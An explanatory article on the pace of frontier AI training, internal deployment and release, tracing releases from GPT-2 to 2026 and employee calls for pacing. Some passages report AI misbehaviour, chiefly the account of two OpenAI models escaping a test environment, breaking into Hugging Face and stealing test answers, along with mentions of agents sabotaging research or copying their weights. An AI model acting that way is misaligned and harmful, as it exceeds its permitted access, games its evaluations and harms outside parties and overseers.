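# How fast to release frontier AI, and researchers' calls to slow down

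## What can be slowed: training, internal use and release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write prose, produce computer code, solve mathematical problems and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas earlier systems mostly did one job each. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The companies largely decide for themselves when to train the next model, when to use it internally and when to release it to the public. In 2026, many of their own employees and some of their chief executives began to argue that the companies are moving too fast.

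Moving faster would bring AI's benefits sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The worry is that capabilities will grow faster than developers can prevent misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or ensure that humans keep control of the models, and faster than labour markets and legislatures can adapt.

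"Speed" can refer to training, internal use or release. A company can develop models quickly and release them slowly, or the reverse, and a delay at one stage may not affect another.

### From training run to release

Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they feed this data to a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the network makes mistakes. These strengths are called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, so for practical purposes the weights are the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The company's leadership decides when to start it.

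Training is harder to undo than internal use or release, as METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A company that finds a problem can withdraw a model from the public or its own staff, which ends the danger from that use. But a thief can still steal the unused weights from a server.

After pretraining, the developers refine the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied. Some of this work aims to make the model more capable, and some aims to align it, which means getting it to pursue what its developers intend. Outside testers such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute may also test the model. The company judges the results, usually against its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards it requires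 at each level of capability.

Next, often well before any customer sees the model, the company's own staff start to use it. Internal deployment means a company's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. Here too the company decides, and few rules constrain it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that current regulation requires little disclosure about internal use and applies mainly to external release. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public release.

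Internal use has its own risks. METR lists misuse by employees, and the possibility that AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps with little supervision) might sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company's machines. OpenAI describes a broadly similar problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. During limited internal use, a model for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, monitored the model more closely, and then restored limited access.

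Companies next give some models to a small group of selected outsiders, such as the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Any access for people outside the company counts as release, and granting it in steps, with time to observe between them, is usually called staged release. The wait for the last step can be long. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff had the first version of Claude Mythos from 24 February 2026, and the general public still did not have it four months later.

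At general release, people typically use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the company keeps the weights and can still change or withdraw the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, which are then called open weights. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

Release is also the stage at which governments have most visibly intervened. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report, including an assessment of catastrophic risks, before they deploy a frontier model publicly. The federal government went further in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. It also reported that OpenAI had to delay general access to GPT-5.6 and offer it in limited tiers, because officials judged its capabilities similar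 to those that had prompted the action against Anthropic.

In practice the stages overlap. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can use an early one while they continue training the model.

### Why internal use matters for pace

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. It happens inside the companies, so it depends on internal deployment and hardly at all on release. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the forecaster Eli Lifland, quotes a passage in which Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At the mild end, companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code or to speed up the calculations on their chips. At the far end, a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and the successor would build another.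 Amodei thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

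Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance. In Amodei's words, it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause or halt stops the development of more capable models, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Both terms are about how capable models become, not when they are released to the public.

### A two-month delay in three different places

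In an invented example, a company has a model called A and plans a successor called B. It pretrains A from 1 January to 31 March 2027, then refines and tests it in April. On 1 May, staff start using A for the research that B requires. Selected partners get access on 1 June, and general release follows on 1 July. Researchers work one and a half times as fast with A as with the previous model. They finish the research for B in three months, so pretraining of B begins on 1 August. A rival company plans to start using an equally good model internally on 1 July and to release it on 1 September.

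| | Staff use A for AI research from | General release of A | Pretraining of B begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1 May | 1 July | 1 August |
| Late release | 1 May | 1 September | 1 August |
| Late use in AI research | 1 July | 1 July | 21 August |
| Late training run, research continues | 1 July | 1 September | 21 August |
| Late training run, research stops too | 1 July | 1 September | 1 October |

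If the company delays only the release, users wait two more months for A, and the rival catches up in the market because its model comes out on the same day. Nothing changes inside the company, where researchers have had A since 1 May and B starts on time.

B might even start early. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), says a release requires filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal work, public relations, and extra training for tasks that only customers care about. All of this slows work on the next model, so staff who don't have to do it in June can work on B instead. Meanwhile, the public falls further behind, getting A four months after the staff do instead of the two originally planned.

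Delaying a release can slow the developer's rivals. Once a model is public, they can use it in their own research or train their models on its outputs, and *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this as plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing at all. Holding A back denies them that help for two months. It also postpones revenue that would pay for chips, but the effect on B is probably small over so short a time.

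Now let the company release A on schedule but keep it out of AI research until 1 July. Users notice nothing at first, although they will get B later. The rival gains, since its researchers can start using A on the same day as the company's own (unless the public version refuses such work). And B slips, but by less than two months, because in the meantime the researchers carry on with the older model. If the wait is *d* and the new model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, the slip is

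*d* × (1 − 1/*s*).

With a two-month wait and *s* at 1.5, B would be delayed by about 20 days. The delay would be five or six days if A made researchers 1.1 times as fast, and about 41 days if it made them three times as fast. The more a model contributes to building its successor, the more it matters to keep it out of that work. METR's figures can't be used to set *s*, because they compare Anthropic's progress with its own earlier pace and do not isolate the extra help from one new model.

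The last possibility is to start A's training run two months late, on 1 March. Everything that happens to A then happens two months later, so users wait until 1 September, and the rival catches up in the laboratory as well as in the market. There are also no weights to steal for two more months. If the researchers keep working with the older model, B again starts on 21 August, as it did when the company kept A out of research. B may start even earlier, because the chips that A would have used in January and February are free for other experiments. B is delayed by the full two months only if the research stops along with the training run.

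The calendar is invented, but Anthropic has taken steps to slow training, internal use and release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, had paused model launches, and would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports a modelled delay of only two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, given that Anthropic's other research continues, and thinks that figure is slightly too low. Anyone who proposes a waiting period therefore has to specify what it blocks. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, lists external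 deployment, internal deployment and the training of later checkpoints as the options.

### Where the positions part

People broadly take three positions on pace. Some want companies to release early and advance fast, so that the benefits come sooner and developers and society learn from real use. Others want to slow down through agreed limits, including Amodei and many of the 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools such limits would need. A third group wants to halt the development of stronger systems, at least for a time. Lifland, for example, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

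Release and capability can move separately, so some proposals would set a different pace for each. Patel wants models to reach the public sooner and self-improvement to go slower, and would bar a company from using a model to build a successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days.

The positions differ on five questions. What would be the benefits and drawbacks of extra time? Does withholding a model from the public reduce the danger if the company keeps using it? Can one company or country slow down alone? How much delay would the proposed limits cause? Who should set the pace?

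## How releases since GPT-2 set the expected speed

At the start of 2019, AI researchers usually published the models they trained, and a laboratory that withheld one had to explain why. By September 2026, even a two-month delay to a company's flagship model required an explanation. A handful of releases in between changed what developers, rivals and customers considered a normal release speed.

### GPT-2 comes out in four steps

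On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs after learning to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth that size and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that people might use the full model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", for example in fake news or phishing messages. OpenAI knew that other laboratories could copy the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the announcement's seven authors.

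In May OpenAI began to call its approach "staged release". It released a larger version of the model at each stage, while selected partners studied the largest versions in private.

| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

The last step came on 5 November, according to Synced (2019), almost nine months after the first.

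The partners measured risks that had been guesses in February. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen which GPT-2 samples to show. In a later Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-size model 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model, since doing so seemed to add little risk. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

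OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full model. This is weak evidence that the delay helped, because GPT-2 may have been too limited to be worth misusing, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. The delay also did not keep the technology scarce. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

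Many researchers thought the caution was publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who study language processing reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason for secrecy except to generate hype. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the episode a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before publication, and that headlines about a "robot apocalypse" followed. It blamed such coverage for spreading misinformation about what AI could do.

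The record doesn't show whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity. It got the publicity, but it also published its findings and eventually the whole model. The complaint that others could easily copy GPT-2 is better supported. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated the model, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the staged release achieved little in this case but thought it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended it in much the same way, saying that developers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create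 them.

Two other groups copied the approach that year. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights private and sold access through a programming interface, so it could release the model early, watch how customers used it and cut them off if necessary.

### LaMDA stays in the laboratory and ChatGPT does not

Google had a comparable chatbot, built on its language model LaMDA, before ChatGPT existed. LaMDA conversed so fluently that a Google engineer came to believe it was sentient. But as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) recounts, the public could try only a limited version, in an app called AI Test Kitchen, starting in August 2022.

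At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which cites CNBC. They worried that its chatbot would give answers that sounded right but were wrong. Entrepreneur adds that Dean said Google had to be more conservative "than a small startup".

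OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because of what other people might do with it, while Google was worried largely about the risks to its own business. It had seen Microsoft take down the chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, after users got it to produce racist messages, and Meta take down the science model Galactica after three days in November 2022. Google also had commercial reasons to wait, since a search engine that gives one answer has less room for advertisements, and the company running it may be liable if the answer does harm. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, said that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

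OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it in the first five days. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that ChatGPT's technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had. But OpenAI had been making its models available to the public for two years and training them on users' reactions. On this account, a company that held its models back fell behind in quality as well as in the market.

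Google changed course within weeks. Its review council for advanced technology met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and Pichai declared a "code red". Deccan Herald carried a New York Times report, based partly on internal slides, that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. In the slides, Google gave priority to accuracy and safety for a chatbot version of its search engine. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation without necessarily preventing them. The company also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, and said in the presentation that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

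Asked about its plans, Google said it was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe. Meta employees were circulating memos that asked for faster approvals. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, said reviews should be efficient but that "the priority is to make the right decisions".

Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after the release of ChatGPT. Selected testers would get access first, and the public within weeks (Fortune, 2023). The accounts from inside Google describe a new competitor but no new safety finding, so the company seems to have accepted more risk because waiting had become more harmful to its business.

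### Five weeks in early 2023

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February. Within days users were posting hostile and bizarre conversations. In the best-known one, the chatbot said its name was Sydney and that it loved Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. Microsoft found that these responses mostly occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions. It limited users to five messages per session and 50 per day, as The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) reported.

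Microsoft defended the early release as the only way to learn. It wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that a product like this "can't be done solely in the lab", and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would have been impossible to discover there. The quick fix partly supports that view, but Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, found that a user in India, Deepa Gupta, had posted strikingly similar replies from a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft did not comment on them, but it confirmed that it had been testing earlier versions of Sydney in India since late 2020.

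If Gupta's post was genuine, a limited release had already exposed the problem, and Microsoft either missed the warning or launched anyway. Staged release gives developers time to observe, but that time is wasted if nobody acts on what users report.

Later accounts raise doubts about the review of GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to check new models before deployment, and Microsoft said in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone through this process. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's directors. According to the Indian news site Madhyamam, Microsoft at first denied the test and confirmed it only after The New Yorker published an investigation in 2026. Microsoft's 2023 statement could still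 be true if the review came after the test. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by TechYes, OpenAI also urged Microsoft to go slowly in putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after six months of safety research, risk assessment and revisions, and people have since judged the patience of other releases against it. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI waited partly because it feared "racing dynamics" that would lower safety standards and bring forward more powerful AI. It hired forecasters with strong records to predict how different launch plans would affect the race. They expected that a further six-month delay and a quieter announcement would each slow the race. OpenAI launched without the extra delay, describing the decision as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

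The six months covered the whole effort, which does not mean that anyone tested the finished model for that long. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, worked with early versions, which failed at the task. It could not train them further for the task, and it did not have the released version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. The centre called its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. Members of the public had also been talking to an early GPT-4 through Bing for five weeks before the official launch.

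Meta released its LLaMA models in the same few weeks, and the release showed that staging can do little once the weights are out. On 24 February, Meta began giving the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread beyond Meta's control. By mid-March, a Stanford group had turned the smallest LLaMA model into a passable chatbot for less than $600. Meta had no way to withdraw LLaMA, unlike Microsoft, which could restrict Bing overnight. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, openly and for most commercial uses.

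Within five weeks, the public had seen a chatbot that its maker had to restrict, a model that its maker could not withdraw, and GPT-4, the strongest model yet. Eight days after GPT-4 appeared, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training anything stronger.

### From months of testing to days

The next reports of hurried testing concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush a new test for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date, according to the Sun Journal. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. The company replied that the launch had been stressful but it had not cut corners. It published its safety document for the model, *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, almost three months after people had started using GPT-4o.

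In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. Its eight sources, who included people who did this work, also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasted the days allowed for o3 with the six months for GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless", a comment City AM repeated in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

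Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same eight people. The comparison with GPT-4 is also loose, because the six months covered research and repeated retraining as well as tests, while the "days" are the time that evaluators had with a new model. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) offers a fairer comparison. It reports that the sources would normally have expected "several months" for the same evaluations, which still suggests a steep fall in testing time. The sources who complained also knew the work from the inside, so their judgement of its thoroughness is harder to dismiss than an outsider's.

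At about the same time, companies became less reliable about publishing safety documents. OpenAI published one for GPT-4.5 on the day of release, 27 February 2025. OpenAI (2025) said that extensive evaluations had found no significant increase in risk over its existing models. It published none for GPT-4.1 in April, saying that the model was not at the frontier. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March, describing the first version as experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July without a safety document and published one in August. OpenAI and Google justified their decisions with labels they chose themselves, but a model labelled "experimental" can do the same harm as one without the label if the same people can use it.

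### The intervals between releases

By 2026 new models were arriving much more often, though flagships were sometimes late. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 September that Google had released four of its fast, cheap Flash models in 106 days but still had not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship that Pichai had promised for June. By then Google's best model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's closely watched capability index, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote "gemini who?" on X. The consultancy Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* had already concluded in the summer that Google was moving to monthly releases because yearly or half-yearly ones had become too slow for business customers. Google sped up further in the autumn. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, with an average of about 16 days between releases. Artificial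 Analysis announced it under a headline about Google's accelerating pace of releases.

Counts like these mix large models with small ones. The table below lists only three companies' flagship models, with the dates the companies announced them. It leaves out smaller and specialised models, as well as OpenAI's separate line of reasoning models, such as o3.

| | 2023 | 2025 | First new flagship of 2026 |
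|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 237 days (GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo) | 96 days on average (GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2) | 84 days (GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4) |
| Anthropic | 126 days on average (Claude to Claude 2 and 2.1) | 93 days on average (Claude Opus 4 to 4.1 and 4.5) | 73 days (Opus 4.5 to 4.6) |
| Google | 210 days (PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.0) | 238 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro) | 93 days (Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro) |

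OpenAI's release intervals shrank by more than half between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic's by about a quarter, while Google's grew slightly. Google's first gap in 2026 was short, but by the time of Fortune's report it had gone more than six months without releasing another flagship. The 2026 figures are single gaps from early in the year, so they are weak evidence of the pace for the whole year.

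Releases come faster partly because each one is a smaller step. OpenAI took 161 days to get from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, then 97 to GPT-5.1 and 29 to GPT-5.2. A company that used to save its improvements for one large release can now ship them in instalments, so its models may not be improving any faster. Customers and rivals still see a new version every few weeks and come to expect that pace.

Short intervals between releases don't prove that companies test each model less. A company that releases a model every month can still test each one for three months if it has three in testing at once. It can also reuse tests from the previous model, and software can now run many of them much faster than people could. What OpenAI's testers told the Financial Times is better evidence of reduced testing, but it covers only one company in one period.

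Automation can speed up only part of testing, as was already clear with GPT-4. OpenAI first had specialists probe the model by hand, then used their findings to help decide which automated tests to build. Software can repeat those tests on every later model within hours, but people may still need weeks to find a new kind of failure in a more capable model. A release schedule measured in weeks leaves little time for that.

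## What AI researchers and engineers say they owe the public

Some people who test and train frontier models say they no longer have enough time. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that safety teams have to "sprint" every few months to keep new risks from reaching society, and will eventually face problems that take longer to solve. His remark is among the comments employees attached to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on speed that more than a thousand of them signed.

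AI researchers and engineers disagree about what they should do. Some say they should stay and build carefully, others that they should warn the public, ask for limits that apply to every company at once, or refuse certain work and leave. Several have done more than one of these.

### Staying, warning and leaving

Klaudia Krawiecka, a security engineer at Meta, wrote that she and her colleagues owe future generations a technology "deployed with intention, not just speed". For those who stay, this means doing the safety work themselves. Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team working on how people can supervise AI more capable than they are, calls the problem tractable and says it needs more research and time. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wants companies to "make safety part of the race" by moving more of their effort into safety research without doing less research overall.

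The case for staying is that somebody has to do this work, and much of it requires access to models that only the companies have. But the same work can help a company ship its next model sooner. Some employees are openly uneasy. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build systems smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

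Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, had worked part-time at Google for a decade when he resigned in the spring of 2023, aged 75. According to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, he left to speak freely about the risks, not to criticise Google. He had not signed that spring's open letters about AI because he did not want to criticise Google or its competitors in public while he still had the job. After resigning, he told the New York Times that companies should not scale up their models further until they understood whether they could control them.

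Hinton was famous and near the end of his career, so he had less to lose by leaving than most employees do. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Hinton endorsed. They argued that AI companies know much about the dangers of their models that outsiders don't, and have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet, and whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many AI risks involve nothing illegal.

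The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay that an employee has already earned;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss such concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

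They accepted that staff should use the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one exists.

Six of the 13 withheld their names, four of them still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory who still worked at either company. This fits the letter's claim that employees feared retaliation. The fear had some basis, because OpenAI had told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign a promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI said it had since reversed the policy, as Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* noted. The letter did not mention speed, but outsiders can hardly judge whether a company is moving too fast without information from inside it. For instance, the public learned what it knows about OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 from eight people who talked to the Financial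 Times.

Other employees have objected to particular ways customers might use AI. In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare, according to *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They took no position on how fast to develop the technology.

Few people who leave an AI company over safety leave the field. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, both left in May 2024. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two of the former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter, share their names with two Anthropic employees on the 2026 list. Such moves can put pressure on the company researchers leave or strengthen one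 they consider more careful, but the researchers still contribute their skills to the competition among AI companies.

### The moratorium of 1974

Biologists have shown that a whole field can pause its work. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, about an experiment Berg's laboratory was considering, which might have put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg then asked other colleagues for their opinions, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, and put that part of the work on hold.

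New techniques soon let biologists join DNA from almost any two organisms, producing what became known as recombinant DNA. On 26 July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking laboratories everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains, one kind would have given bacteria a resistance that their species did not already have. The other would have linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the suspension as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

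The pause in recombinant DNA work lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers, officials and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health and its counterparts abroad then issued guidelines that banned some experiments and required physical and biological containment for others. They relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, and by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated (Berg and Singer, 1995, *The recombinant DNA controversy*).

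Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, credited the success mainly to the scientists having raised the alarm themselves. The public trusted them because they called attention to risks in their own experiments, against their own interests, before anyone had accused them of anything. They also acted before a settled opposition could form. It helped, too, that the pause covered only two kinds of experiment and was tied to a planned conference. According to Fredrickson, most of the scientists worked in universities or non-profit laboratories, relied on public money and were used to regulating themselves. A funding agency could therefore use its grants to enforce the rules.

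Frontier AI lacks most of these conditions. Companies pay for the research themselves and compete for customers, so no funding agency has comparable power over them. Biologists could also name the experiments that worried them, whereas AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work even for later disputes in biology, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, partly because of "economic self-interest". Stanford did apply for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, but no company yet had a product to lose. The research organisation RAND compared AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption, and concluded that none was a perfect model for governing AI.

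Historians and other scholars also dispute how good a model Asilomar was. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls its reputation as the founding example of scientific self-regulation "near-mythic". InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* points out that public interest groups took no part. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempted court bans after the conference. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, repeated some of Asilomar's mistakes when it held an invitation-only conference on AI principles and later called for a pause so that experts could write the rules.

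By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health from them. Opponents of an AI slowdown can fairly cite this as a case of experts worrying about a danger that did not exist. But the false alarm did little harm, because the pause was short and regulators loosened the rules as they learned more.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

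In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared about a week later, on 28 July, with support from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026).

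*Pacing the Frontier* argues that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may then need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

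The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. They also do not specify what the tools should be, how much slower progress should become, or what evidence should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some of the coverage missed this, including ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development.

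The open letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and 267 signed anonymously. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August, and it later reached 1,386. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that xAI was conspicuously missing.

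OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development may become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. Neither company committed to a slower schedule in its endorsement. In September, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI laws in turn called on the companies to work together on pacing themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

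Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, welcomed the statement but found it far too mild. He wrote that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing would close it at once, and would not begin by saying that it could lead to "dramatically better commutes". He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Thezvi agreed with that wording but thought it would have lost many signatures, and regarded the statement's vagueness as deliberate. The vagueness let people with very different views sign the same text, as their comments show.

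### Where the signatories disagree

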